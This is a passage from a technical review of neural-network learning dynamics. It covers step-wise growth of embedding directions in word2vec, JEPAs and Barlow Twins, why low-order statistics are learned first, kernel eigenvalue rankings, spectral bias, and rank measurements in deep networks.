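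| Factorisation of the logarithm matrix | 8.4% |

The third row is the most useful for the theory. Its method uses only word counts and a standard eigenvector calculation, with no training, yet it scores within two points of word2vec.

Another experiment, on news and other contemporary English, separated the effects of the two simplifications. The quartic loss hardly changed the growth curves, except that it stopped the weights from drifting upwards late in training. The clean separation between directions came from the choice of weights. The neat steps in the theory therefore depend on a setting that word2vec only approximates.

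### Topics first, analogies spread over many steps

The first directions both models learned on Wikipedia correspond to common topics in the encyclopedia. The words closest to the first direction are personal names such as "jones", "scott" and "frank", which suggests biography. The second direction is about government ("council", "national", "established") and the third is about geography ("adjacent", "located", "road"). Warfare appears around the tenth or eleventh direction. By the hundredth, the closest words no longer have an obvious theme. For the approximate model, they include "doctor", "bar", "oregon" and "ultimate".

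The model doesn't learn more abstract relationships in separate steps of their own. To study them, Karkada and colleagues took about 30 word pairs with the same relationship, such as a verb's past tense and its "-ing" form, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. A perfectly encoded relationship would give the same difference vector for every pair. The actual differences each combined a part common to all the pairs, made up mainly of a handful of the top directions, with variation that looked random. For the verb pairs, many of these directions had to do with history or change over time.

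As the model gains directions, it first picks up more of the common part. Later directions add mostly noise, so the common part becomes harder to distinguish. Accuracy on analogies can still stay high, because the embeddings of all words also move further apart and the correct answer has fewer close competitors. So a model can acquire an ability gradually over many steps, and its geometric basis can get worse while the test score stays high. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a condition under which analogies by addition work: a few weakly correlated hidden properties, each with distinct values, must drive which words occur together.

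As in the Barlow Twins model, every direction reflects second-order statistics, here pair counts. The solution requires a single embedding per word, whereas the original word2vec trains two.

Karkada and colleagues applied the same expansion to SimCLR, an image model, and again obtained a matrix factorisation, assuming the network's features stay fixed. They therefore expect SimCLR to learn in steps from a small initialisation, a case the exact solution for Barlow Twins had not covered.

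### Next-token prediction

A language model predicts the next token from a whole context, not from a single neighbouring word. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, study a simplified version of this task. Their data matrix has a row for each token and a column for each context. They set an entry to 1 if the token ever follows that context in the training data and to 0 otherwise, so the matrix ignores how often the token follows it. They then subtract each column's average from its entries.

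Since this matrix isn't square, singular values take the place of eigenvalues. Each singular direction pairs a pattern over tokens with a pattern over contexts. With a squared-error loss and small initial weights, the model is equivalent to the two-matrix network of Saxe and colleagues, and it learns each direction after a time inversely proportional to that direction's singular value.

In one experiment, sentences paired organisms with their attributes, such as living in water or growing roots. The strongest direction separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer trained on these sentences distinguished the broad categories by its 20th pass through the data (epoch 20), but learned many of the finer ones only between epochs 40 and 200.

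The theory needs several assumptions that ordinary language models violate:

- Training can give each context any embedding it likes, as if the network that computes the embeddings placed no limits on them.
- The embeddings have at least as many coordinates as the vocabulary has tokens. Most language models have far fewer.
- The timing result uses squared error. The usual loss for language models ties the directions together and lets the network's outputs grow without limit.

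The transformer experiment suggests that the order can hold without these assumptions, but it used only a tiny artificial language. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also examined the published language model GPT-2, but only after training, so that test provides little evidence about the order of learning. In more natural text, single directions often had no clear meaning. Recognisable groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months appeared only in combinations of the first five to seven directions.

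### Why predicting embeddings can fail

Collapse has a high loss in the models described so far, but in a JEPA it can have a loss of zero. If both encoders output the same constant vector for every input, the predictor can match it by outputting that constant too. *LeJEPA* (2025) compares the search for ways to prevent collapse to "a game of Whac-A-Mole".

Theoretical work on this problem began with *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021). They studied BYOL and SimSiam, two methods that match the embeddings of different views of the same image without any loss term that pushes embeddings apart. As in a JEPA, one branch contains an encoder and a predictor, and the other supplies the target. A stop-gradient makes each update treat the target as fixed. Tian and colleagues showed that in a linear version, removing either the predictor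 or the stop-gradient makes the encoder's weights shrink to zero.

With both in place, the outcome depends on the size of the weights. Let p be the predictor's strength along one direction and η the weight decay, a constant pull of all weights towards zero. If the target encoder copies the encoder, both parts learn at the same rate and the two views are identical, the equation becomes

dp/dt = p²(1 − p) − ηp

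The encoder's strength settles at the same value as the predictor's, so the two grow or vanish together. For η = 0.09, p stops changing at 0, 0.1 and 0.9. A direction that starts below 0.1 shrinks to 0, and one that starts above 0.1 ends at 0.9. If η is above 0.25, every direction collapses.

Tian and colleagues derived this equation by assuming that the data vary equally in all directions. The data therefore provide no basis for ordering the directions, and chance differences in the initial weights determine which ones survive. In their experiments, which did not need that assumption, they trained BYOL on photographs from the STL-10 dataset. Some eigenvalues of the embeddings grew while others shrank towards zero, and the predictor's eigenvectors gradually lined up with those of the embeddings.

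They then computed the predictor directly from these eigenvectors instead of training it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this gave 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor. The linear theory therefore seems to capture much of what the predictor does, even in a deep network.

### Drive against decay

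In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to JEPAs and let the data differ between directions. In their linear model, the context encoder receives an input with some entries masked, and the target encoder receives the whole input. They linearised the training equations around collapse, keeping only the terms that matter when both encoders are close to zero.

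If w and u are the strengths of the context and target encoders in one mode, the equations are

dw/dt = γu − σw

du/dt = β(w − u)

The drive γ pulls the context encoder towards the target. The decay σ comes from the same squared error, which also penalises large predictions. The number β sets how quickly the target encoder follows the context encoder.

Now suppose that both strengths change as e^(rt). Substituting this into the equations gives

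r² + (β + σ)r + βσ(1 − μ) = 0, where μ = γ/σ

The two solutions for r have a negative sum, −(β + σ), and their product is βσ(1 − μ). If μ is above 1, the product is negative, so one solution is positive and the mode grows. If μ is below 1, both solutions are negative and the mode dies out. With σ = β = 1, for example, the mode grows at rate 0.41 when γ = 2 and shrinks when γ = 0.5.

The speed of the target encoder affects how fast a mode grows but not whether it grows. With γ = 2, σ = 1 and β = 0.01, the growth rate falls from 0.41 to about 0.01 but stays positive. A slow-moving target encoder therefore can't make a mode grow if its μ is below 1, at least in this linear model.

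### Which modes pass the threshold

Each mode pairs one direction in the data with one direction in the embedding, and μ is the product of a data factor for the first and a predictor factor for the second. The data factor measures how strongly the masked input predicts the full input along the data direction. The predictor factor depends on the predictor's weights. The drive passes through the predictor once and the decay twice, so doubling all the predictor's weights doubles γ, quadruples σ and halves μ. A predictor that starts too large can therefore cause collapse.

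Suppose a table has five columns, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The context view keeps each entry with probability 0.5, the target keeps each coordinate of its embedding with probability 0.9, and the predictor is fixed and passes its input through unchanged. For a direction with covariance eigenvalue s, μ is then 1.8s/(s + 1), so a mode grows only if s is above 1.25.

| Eigenvalue s | μ | Outcome |
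|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.29 | grows |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | grows |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | dies out |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | dies out |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | dies out |

In directions with large eigenvalues, several columns vary together, so the visible entries help to predict the hidden ones. Only two of the five directions have large eigenvalues, so the growing part of the encoder responds to only those two directions of the input. Its rank therefore can't exceed two, even if the embedding has 100 coordinates.

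De Melo Costa and colleagues call this limit the rank budget. In general, it is the smallest of four counts: data directions that appear in at least one growing mode, embedding directions that appear in at least one, inputs, and coordinates. The number of growing modes can be higher than the rank budget. For example, two data directions and three embedding directions can combine into six growing modes, but a matrix built from them has a rank of at most two.

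The derivation treats the predictor as fixed, although it actually trains along with the encoder. This makes little difference near collapse, because the predictor's gradient depends on the square of the encoder's strength and so is tiny. The analysis also assumes that the modes are decoupled. For this to hold, the covariance of the masked input and its covariance with the full input must have the same eigenvectors, and so must the two matrices that describe the predictor's effect on drive and decay. Otherwise, the modes influence one another and μ can't be calculated separately for each. De Melo Costa and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable when masking is mild and the predictor's weights are close to a rotation.

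Weight decay raises the threshold from 1 to 1 + η/σ, which also explains why small starts collapse in the model of Tian and colleagues. When p = 0.05 in the earlier example, the drive is 0.05 and the decay is 0.0025, so μ is 20. This is below the threshold of 37 for η = 0.09, so the direction dies out. Shrinking the predictor raises μ, but it also weakens the drive until weight decay exceeds it.

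### The test on 810 runs

De Melo Costa and colleagues trained 810 models with linear encoders on three tabular datasets, varying the predictor's initial scale and the amount of masking. They calculated each model's rank budget at the start and compared it with the effective rank its embeddings reached. The correlation was 0.91 on two of the datasets and 0.62 on the third. The largest eigenvalues of the third dataset are almost equal, so even a small violation of the decoupling assumption mixes its modes.

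The loss was also misleading in these runs. Among models that saw most of each input, those with small initial predictors ended with an average effective rank of 16.3, a loss of 0.098 and a normalised accuracy of 0.87. Those with large initial predictors had a lower loss, 0.031, but an effective rank of only 5.9 and an accuracy of 0.59.

The evidence for deep image networks is weaker. De Melo Costa and colleagues designed a transformer predictor that initially passes its input through almost unchanged. In I-JEPA models trained briefly on ImageNet, it raised the effective rank from 107 to 189 and accuracy from 25.2% to 31.7%. But when they froze the predictor at initialization, the embeddings collapsed and the whole gain disappeared. On images, the predictor's later training therefore matters as well as its initial state. The researchers claim the numerical link between rank budget and effective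 rank only for tabular data.

Some JEPAs prevent collapse differently, by adding a penalty that keeps the embeddings spread out. Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026) found in *λ-JEPA* that this can fail to prevent collapse in the encoder, which is the part of the network that people keep. The penalty usually acts on the output of the projector, which can have a high rank even when the encoder's output has a low one. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. A nonlinear projector can output that number together with its absolute value. These two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the projector's output has rank two even though the encoder's output has rank one.

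### Which features a JEPA learns first

The directions that do grow need not grow in the same order as in a model that reconstructs its input. In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) compared a linear reconstruction network with a linear JEPA. Given an input x, the reconstruction network predicts a related target y, while the JEPA predicts the embedding of y.

Each feature has a covariance between x and y and a regression coefficient, which is that covariance divided by the feature's variance in x. Suppose x and y share a signal but have independent noise. A feature with signal variance 2 and noise variance 2 has a covariance of 2 and a regression coefficient of 0.5. A feature with signal variance 1 and no noise varies less but is easier to predict, with a covariance of 1 and a regression coefficient of 1.

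If λ is the covariance, ρ the regression coefficient and L the number of layers in the encoder, the encoder's strength w for one feature obeys

JEPA: dw/dt = λw^(3 − 1/L) − (λ/ρ)w³

Reconstruction: dw/dt = λw^(2 − 1/L) − (λ/ρ)w³

The equations differ only in one exponent, but a feature's final strength is ρ^L in the JEPA and ρ^(L/(L + 1)) in the reconstruction model. With five layers, a feature with ρ = 0.9 ends at 0.59 in the JEPA and one with ρ = 0.5 ends at 0.03. In the reconstruction model, they end at 0.92 and 0.56. A deep JEPA therefore almost discards noisy features that a reconstruction model keeps.

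The order of learning can differ too. Littwin and colleagues trained both models on artificial data in which the features with the highest covariance had the lowest regression coefficients. The reconstruction model learned the features in order of covariance, but the JEPA learned them in the opposite order.

The strength of this effect depends on depth and on the initial weights. Suppose two features have equal covariance and regression coefficients of 1 and 0.5, and both start at a strength of 0.00001. By Littwin and colleagues' formula, a five-layer JEPA takes about 15% longer to learn the noisier feature, but a two-layer one takes only about 0.5% longer. With extremely small initial weights, covariance determines the order in both tasks. Complete reversals therefore need a deep encoder, initial weights that aren't too small, or similar covariances. The exact solutions also assume that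 the features are uncorrelated and that the initial weights have a special form, although the simulations used ordinary random weights.

Features can also be correlated. For example, the colour of a traffic light is hard to predict, so a rule that judged each feature separately would leave it out, even though it helps to predict whether the cars will stop. *Predictive Closure* (2026) argues that a JEPA selects features as sets, and its controlled experiments found that unpredictable features can become better represented when they help to predict others.

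### Late directions and missing directions

In the word-embedding model, every direction with a positive eigenvalue will eventually appear if the embedding has enough coordinates. For the Wikipedia data, about 4,800 of the 10,000 eigenvalues are non-negative, so a model with 200 coordinates can learn only a small fraction of the directions. Word counts alone determine the ranking of the directions, and one that is missing early in training usually appears later.

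In the JEPA model, a direction may be missing because its μ is below 1, in which case neither more training nor more coordinates will help. Whether μ is below 1 doesn't depend only on the data, since a smaller initial predictor or lighter masking can move the same direction across the threshold.

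## Why theory expects low-order statistics to be learned first

The models of Barlow Twins and word2vec rank embedding directions by eigenvalue, but they don't explain why a network should use the averages in its data before the covariances, or the covariances before higher-order statistics. Different researchers have looked for the reason in the formula for the expected loss, the amount of data each kind of statistic requires, and the kernels that describe very wide networks.

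### The loss as a sum of moments

Belrose and colleagues start from a Taylor expansion, which rewrites a smooth function as a sum of powers of the distance from a chosen point. Let L(x) be the loss on an input x, and let μ be the average input. If x is a single number, averaging the expansion over the data gives

average loss = L(μ) + L″(μ)m₂/2 + L‴(μ)m₃/6 + L⁗(μ)m₄/24 + …

where m₂ is the average of (x − μ)², m₃ the average of (x − μ)³, and so on. The term with the first derivative vanishes because x − μ averages zero. The mean therefore sets the point where we take the derivatives, the variance multiplies the second derivative, and each higher moment multiplies a higher derivative. With many variables, covariances also appear beside the second derivatives, and averages of three-variable products beside the third.

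If only the first few terms matter, the loss depends only on low-order statistics. Suppose the loss is cosh(ax), where a is a weight and cosh(y) = (e^y + e^(−y))/2. Let the inputs x be either flips of a fair coin marked +1 and −1 or draws from a standard Gaussian. The two distributions have the same moments up to the third. For a = 0.1, the average loss is 1.00500 on the coin and 1.00501 on the Gaussian. For a = 2, it is 3.76 on the coin and 7.39 on the Gaussian. The fourth and higher moments hardly affect the loss until the weight grows.

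Belrose and colleagues argue that most networks start out in the first situation. If every input value lies between 0 and 1, multiplying more values together never makes the product larger, so higher moments tend to be smaller. But there are also many more of them. A colour image with 3,072 pixel values has about 4.7 million distinct second-order moments and 4.8 billion third-order ones. When the values are independent, the decrease in the moments' size roughly offsets the increase in their number. The factorials in the denominators then make each order contribute much less than the one before, as long as the derivatives aren't unusually large. Real pixels are far from independent, so this is only a rough estimate.

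The expansion holds at every stage of training, so it doesn't by itself imply an order of learning. Belrose and colleagues suggest, heuristically, that training increases the higher-order terms by aligning the derivatives with the moments, and that it "seems natural to suppose" that this happens in order. They add that the low-order terms account for most of the loss at the start, so gradient descent would plausibly reduce them first. Neither argument includes an analysis of how the weights change during training, and a term can be a large part of the loss without being easy to reduce.

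The expansion also assumes the loss is smooth enough for the series to converge. Networks with ReLUs violate this assumption, although smooth functions can approximate a ReLU to any accuracy.

Refinetti and colleagues followed the weights during learning, but only for a single neuron that learns to separate two labelled classes. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) summarises their series expansion of the weights. The leading term is the difference between the class means. The next term turns the weights towards Fisher's linear discriminant, a rule that relies less on directions in which each class varies a lot. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, but the variance within each class is 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second. The leading term weights the coordinates equally, while Fisher's rule gives the first nine times as much weight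 as the second. Non-Gaussian statistics affect the weights only from the third order of the series.

### Moments of text

Belrose and colleagues applied the same reasoning to language models using their theorem that n-gram frequencies are moments of text when each token is represented as a one-hot vector. This vector has a 1 for the token at that position and a 0 for every other item in the vocabulary.

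Conversely, every moment of the encoded text is the probability that certain tokens appear at certain positions. This includes moments that multiply an entry by itself, since squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it.

A pixel's mean doesn't determine its variance, but in one-hot encoded text, an entry that equals 1 with probability p always has variance p(1 − p). For text, the order of a statistic is therefore the number of different positions it involves.

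A language model's first layer replaces each token's one-hot vector with an embedding. A second theorem shows that if two sources of text have the same n-gram statistics up to order k, their embeddings have the same moments up to order k. For example, if a model embeds A as 2 and B as 5, the average product of the first two embeddings is 4P(AA) + 10P(AB) + 10P(BA) + 25P(BB), which depends only on the probabilities of token pairs.

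These theorems don't involve distance. If language models learn low orders first, they should learn pairs before triples, but the theorems give no reason to expect them to learn neighbouring pairs before distant ones.

### Higher-order statistics need more data

In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026), the order of learning follows from a proof about training itself. The setting is a simple denoiser and artificial data from the mixed cumulant model, in which only two directions carry any structure. Each input is

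x = aλu + bνv + z

where u and v are fixed directions and z is Gaussian noise. The number λ comes from a standard Gaussian, so it only adds variance along u. The number ν is a coin flip, +1 or −1. The noise is weaker along v by just enough to keep the total variance there at 1, the same as in an ordinary direction. If λ and ν are independent, the covariance matrix therefore reveals u but not v. Bardone and colleagues compare u to a broad pattern of light and dark in a photograph, and v to a small edge.

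The denoiser has one neuron with d weights, and training rescales the weight vector w to length 1 after every step. Learning v means turning w towards it, so the overlap α = w·v measures progress. The overlap is 1 when w points along v and about 1/√d when w is random, so with d = 100 it starts near 0.1.

The overlap's growth rate depends on k, the diffusion information exponent, which is the lowest order at which the data differ from Gaussian noise in a way the denoiser can use. For u, k is 2 because the variance differs. For v, k is 4 because the coin matches the Gaussian in its first three moments but differs in the fourth. While the overlap α is small, it grows at a rate proportional to α^(k − 1).

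With suitable units of time, the equation is dα/dt = α for k = 2 and dα/dt = α³ for k = 4. The overlap α takes 1.6 units to grow from 0.1 to 0.5 for k = 2, and 48 units for k = 4. With d = 10,000, the overlap starts near 0.01, and the times to reach 0.5 become 3.9 and about 5,000. For k = 4, the time is roughly proportional to d.

The number of samples needed grows even faster. Each step uses one new sample, so its gradient is noisy. To keep the noise from swamping the signal in a run of n samples, the step size must stay below about 1/√(nd), so n steps cover at most about √(n/d) units of time. For k = 4, the run must cover about d units of time, so n must be about d³. In general, the denoiser needs about d^(k − 1) samples. Bardone and colleagues proved that this many are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that with far fewer the overlap stays near zero.

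Ignoring constants and logarithms, a denoiser with d = 100 needs about 10² samples to find u and 10⁶ to find v. If both directions are present and λ and ν are independent, the denoiser finds u long before v, which is a distributional simplicity bias proved for a self-supervised task.

The predicted gap is too large for real images, however. Bardone and colleagues trained a diffusion network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels, and it began to use higher-order statistics after about 1,000 steps of 100 images each, or about 10⁵ images in total. The predicted d³ is about 10⁹. Other algorithms might need only about d^(k/2) samples, but that is still around 10⁶. Bardone and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their artificial data, in which the covariances contain no information about the higher-order structure.

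### When the hard direction becomes easy, or never appears

That changes if λ and ν are correlated. Suppose u and v are perpendicular, a and b are both 1, and the average of λν is 0.5. The variance is 2 along u and 1 along v, but the covariance between the two directions is 0.5 instead of 0. The top eigenvector of the covariance matrix therefore has an overlap of 0.38 with v, and so does a denoiser that has learned only this second-order direction. Under the equation dα/dt = α³, α would take 1.4 units of time to grow from 0.38 to 0.5, compared with 48 from a random start.

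Bardone and colleagues proved that with a positive correlation, the number of samples needed to learn v falls from about d³ to about d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires the initial weights to have overlaps of the same sign with u and v, which is true of about half of random initializations. So how long a network takes to learn a statistic depends both on its order and on whether lower-order statistics point in the same direction.

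Rescaling the weights also matters. Without it, the gradient includes a term that changes the length of w but not its direction, and for many common nonlinear functions this term shortens w. The pull towards v is proportional to α³, which is only 0.001 when α is 0.1, so the shortening outweighs it. Both the weights and the overlap then shrink towards zero, and the denoiser never learns v. This happens even if the neuron's nonlinear function is the one that would give the best possible denoiser once w pointed along v.

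In experiments with d = 100, a single neuron without the rescaling did get stuck at zero, but a layer of 100 neurons learned v. Deeper networks with some smooth nonlinear functions, such as tanh, also learned it. A network can therefore fail to learn a higher-order direction because it is too narrow, much as a JEPA can fail to learn a direction because its predictor starts too large.

### Kernels rank functions by degree

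The results for the mixed cumulant model concern a single neuron. Very wide networks are at the other extreme, and they train like linear models with a fixed kernel K. An eigenfunction of K is a function φ that the kernel only rescales, meaning that the average of K(x, x′)φ(x′) over the data x′ is λφ(x), where λ is the eigenvalue. These networks learn eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first.

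Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, worked out the order for data spread evenly over a sphere in a large number of dimensions, d. They considered kernels that depend only on the dot product of two inputs, which include the tangent kernels of ordinary fully connected networks. The eigenfunctions of these kernels are polynomials, grouped by degree into constants, linear functions, quadratic functions and so on. With about d^l training examples, the model has learned the polynomials of degree below l, is learning those of degree l, and has learned nothing of higher degree. For d = 100, linear functions take roughly 100 examples, quadratic ones 10,000 and cubic ones a million.

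Linear functions usually have larger eigenvalues than quadratic ones, largely because there are fewer of them. In 100 dimensions, there are 100 independent linear functions and about 5,000 independent quadratic ones. The eigenvalues must add up to a fixed total, so each quadratic function usually gets a far smaller share.

The eigenvalues don't always fall with each increase in degree, though. For inputs made of +1s and −1s, *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) proves the weaker result that they never rise from one even degree to the next (0, 2, 4) or from one odd degree to the next (1, 3, 5). The theorem doesn't establish how even degrees compare with odd ones, so a quadratic function could be learned before a linear one.

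Networks whose kernels change during training can follow the same order. In *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a two-layer network with ordinary initial weights and Gaussian inputs spread equally in all directions. The target was a sum of identical nonlinear functions, each applied to one of r hidden directions. They proved that the network fits the target's average first, then its second-degree part, and then the parts of degree four and above (the setup has no odd-degree parts). Ignoring constants and logarithms, these stages end at times 1/r, 1 and r.

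This order therefore does not require small initial weights. In this network, the total size of the weights stays roughly constant after the first stage, so as weights along useful directions grow, the others shrink. The proof uses labelled data and a slightly modified gradient flow, but ordinary gradient descent behaved similarly in a simulation.

### Uneven data mixes the degrees

Real data vary much more in some directions than in others, which changes the ranking. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, propose a formula for this case. It covers rotation-invariant kernels, whose values don't change when all the inputs rotate together. Each eigenfunction is approximately a product of Hermite polynomials, which are the natural polynomials for Gaussian data, and its eigenvalue is

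λ = c × γ₁^p₁ × γ₂^p₂ × …

Here γᵢ is the variance of the data along the i-th eigenvector of its covariance matrix, pᵢ is the polynomial's degree along that eigenvector, and c depends only on the total degree. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, c is proportional to 1/σ² for linear functions, 1/σ⁴ for quadratic ones and 1/σ⁶ for cubic ones.

Suppose the data have variance 4 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and σ² is 40. Let z₁ and z₂ be the coordinates along these directions, each rescaled to variance 1. Apart from the constant function, which comes first, and a factor common to all the eigenvalues, the ranking is:

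| Function | Degree | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 0.1 |
| (z₁² − 1)/√2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| z₂ | 1 | 0.0025 |
| (z₁³ − 3z₁)/√6 | 3 | 0.001 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 0.00025 |

A quadratic function of the strong direction ranks above a linear function of the weak one, and a cubic function of the strong direction ranks above a quadratic function of the weak one. If both directions had variance 1, both linear functions would have an eigenvalue of 0.025 and every quadratic function would have an eigenvalue of 0.000625, so degree alone would determine the order.

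Karkada and Turnbull's group proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) separately derives upper and lower bounds on the eigenvalues that agree with it. For kernels in general it remains an approximation, and *Learning between the peaks* (2026) adopts a version of it as a conjecture. The formula worked well on several image datasets, including ImageNet, but less well on handwritten digits and tabular data, which are less Gaussian. It also fails if the kernel is too narrow.

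The ranking seems to hold beyond fixed kernels. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks to reproduce individual Hermite polynomials of Gaussian data and of CIFAR images. These networks learned their own features, but the training time was still close to proportional to 1/√λ. By that rule, a network would take about twice as long to learn z₂ as to learn the quadratic function of z₁.

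### How the order of directions relates to the order of statistics

In the linear model of Simon and colleagues, every step depends on second-order statistics, and the eigenvalues determine which directions the model learns first. The distributional simplicity bias is the tendency to learn lower-order statistics before higher-order ones.

With a nonlinear kernel, the two rankings can differ. When both views of each image are identical, the kernel version of the model learns the top eigenfunctions of its kernel. With the eigenvalues in the table and a starting strength of 0.001, the linear model's formula for τ gives times of about 20, 230 and 990 for the first three steps. The first and third steps add linear features, and the second adds a quadratic one.

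The variance of a linear feature is a second-order statistic, but the variance of a quadratic feature involves fourth-order moments. For (z₁² − 1)/√2, the variance is (m₄ − 1)/2, where m₄ is the average of z₁⁴. This equals 1 for Gaussian data, where m₄ is 3. If z₁ were a coin flip between +1 and −1, the covariance matrix would be the same, but z₁² would always be 1 and the feature would always be zero, so the model would skip the step where it learns that feature. A fourth-order statistic can therefore determine whether one step happens, even though a later step depends only on the covariance.

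The choice between moments and cumulants also matters here. If the data are Gaussian, the covariance matrix fixes m₄, and the quadratic feature contains no information beyond second order. Artificial data with the same means and covariances would then produce the same quadratic step. Testing whether a network has started to use higher-order statistics therefore requires non-Gaussian data.

### Spectral bias

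Spectral bias, the tendency to fit slowly varying functions first, is easy to confuse with both. It concerns the frequency of the learned function, meaning how rapidly its output changes with the input.

How rapidly a function varies as its input changes is different from the frequency of patterns within an image. For example, the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels captures fine detail, but it varies slowly because it is a linear function of the pixels. The sine of 1,000 times an image's average brightness varies rapidly, even though it ignores fine detail. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, separated the two kinds of frequency and found spectral bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The two kinds are not completely independent, since the bias was sensitive to the low image frequencies that dominate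 natural images.

For points spread evenly around a circle, a wave's frequency equals its polynomial degree. For example, cos 2θ completes two cycles and equals 2x² − 1, where x is the horizontal coordinate, so it has degree two. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that the time to learn frequency k on such data grows as k², so frequency 8 takes about 16 times as long as frequency 2. It also finds that two-layer networks without bias terms, the constants that neurons normally add to their inputs, can't learn odd frequencies, so they can learn frequency 4 but not frequency 3.

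When data are less regular than this, the shape of the dataset also matters. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a more complicated surface. For instance, if the data lie along a curve that winds back and forth, a label can alternate rapidly along the curve while changing only slowly across the space around it.

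Nobody has yet derived spectral bias and the distributional simplicity bias from a single principle. Biderman and colleagues suggest that both may arise because networks are biased towards patterns that occur unusually often in their training data. Natural data, or the way people collect it, may happen to make these common patterns easy to describe with low-order statistics and low frequencies. If so, data with common but complicated patterns could reverse the usual order.

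## Embedding rank measured while deep networks train

The solvable models predict that embeddings gain directions one after another, but they assume linear networks, fixed kernels or weights close to collapse. To test the prediction in deep networks, researchers compute the embeddings of a fixed set of inputs at many points in training and track the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix. In image networks trained with Barlow Twins and similar losses, the eigenvalues rise one after another, although the steps are less distinct under ordinary settings. In language models, the effective rank falls, rises and then falls again.

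### How to read a step

Researchers usually plot the loss and the eigenvalues against training time. In a clear step, one eigenvalue climbs from near zero to about the level of those already learned, and the loss drops at the same time. Both then stay roughly flat until the next eigenvalue climbs.

Plotting the eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, so a direction is visible long before it affects the loss. In the linear Barlow Twins model with eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance along the last direction grows from about 0.000003 to 0.1 during the long plateau before the final step.

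A curve in these plots may not follow the same embedding direction throughout training. Software sorts the eigenvalues by size at each checkpoint, so the third curve shows whichever eigenvalue is third largest at that checkpoint. If two directions swap places, their curves meet and separate again, and the plot doesn't show the swap. To detect it, researchers have to compare the eigenvectors too.

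### From one hidden layer to ResNet-50

Simon and colleagues moved from their linear model to realistic networks in stages, starting with a one-hidden-layer network trained with the Barlow Twins loss from small initial weights. Like the linear model, it learned in steps.

They then trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on STL-10 photographs, with separate runs for the Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg losses. They used smaller initial weights than usual and a low learning rate to make any steps easier to see. All three losses fell in steps, and a new eigenvalue rose from near zero at each step.

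The number of directions was expected to grow, because the Barlow Twins loss penalises collapse and successful training therefore has to spread the embeddings out. The staircase is more informative, because the loss doesn't require the directions to arrive separately and a network could in principle strengthen them all at once. The staircase also goes beyond the theory, since Simon and colleagues had solved only the Barlow Twins model and had assumed a fixed kernel.

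The steps were less distinct in ResNets trained with standard settings. The eigenvalues started in a low band instead of near zero, then moved to a high band, perhaps a few at a time. It was still possible to tell which directions the network had learned, but not to match each direction to its own drop in the loss.

The linear model also predicts overlapping steps when the initial weights are large or the eigenvalues are close together, so this result doesn't contradict it. But the result is weaker evidence for the model, because a network that learned its features in small groups would produce much the same result.

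Simon and colleagues found steps in the hidden layers as well as in the final embeddings. This matters because people later use the embeddings from a layer before the projector.

### How well the kernel predicts what the network learns

Simon and colleagues tested whether a deep network learns the particular directions the theory predicts, which ordered steps alone don't show. They calculated the predicted embeddings from the network's tangent kernel and scored how closely their span matched that of the network's actual embeddings. A score of 1 means the two spans coincide, and unrelated spans would score about 0.025 by chance.

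The kernel at the start of training predicted the embeddings poorly. The kernel after training did much better, scoring between 0.52 and 0.62, so it accounted for a little over half of what the networks had learned.

The theory assumes that these two kernels are nearly the same, but in these networks they clearly weren't. The kernel must have changed during training, as the work of Jacot and colleagues on small initial weights would suggest. A score above one half is still far better than chance, but researchers can't use a kernel they can measure only after training to predict which directions the network will learn. The evidence that deep networks learn directions in sequence is therefore stronger than the evidence for a formula that predicts which ones come next.

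### BYOL

BYOL was an exception, as Simon and colleagues saw no immediate steps when they tried it. A simplified linear model by Tian and colleagues suggests one possible reason, though this is only a guess. In their model, weight decay shrinks a direction to zero if it starts too weak, so the small initial weights that sharpen the steps in Barlow Twins might suppress directions in BYOL.

Richemond, Tam and colleagues did measure growth during BYOL training in *The Edge of Orthogonality* (2023), published a month earlier. They replaced BYOL's usual predictor with a single matrix and showed that the best such matrix for a given batch is close to an orthogonal projection, which keeps some directions unchanged and deletes the rest. Its eigenvalues are all near 1 or 0, so counting those near 1 gives the number of directions it keeps.

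They tracked this number with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For singular values of 1, 1 and 0.1, the stable rank is 2.01. Over 100 passes through ImageNet with a ResNet-50 encoder, the predictor's stable rank rose, mostly without reversals, and a growing share of its eigenvalues settled near 1.

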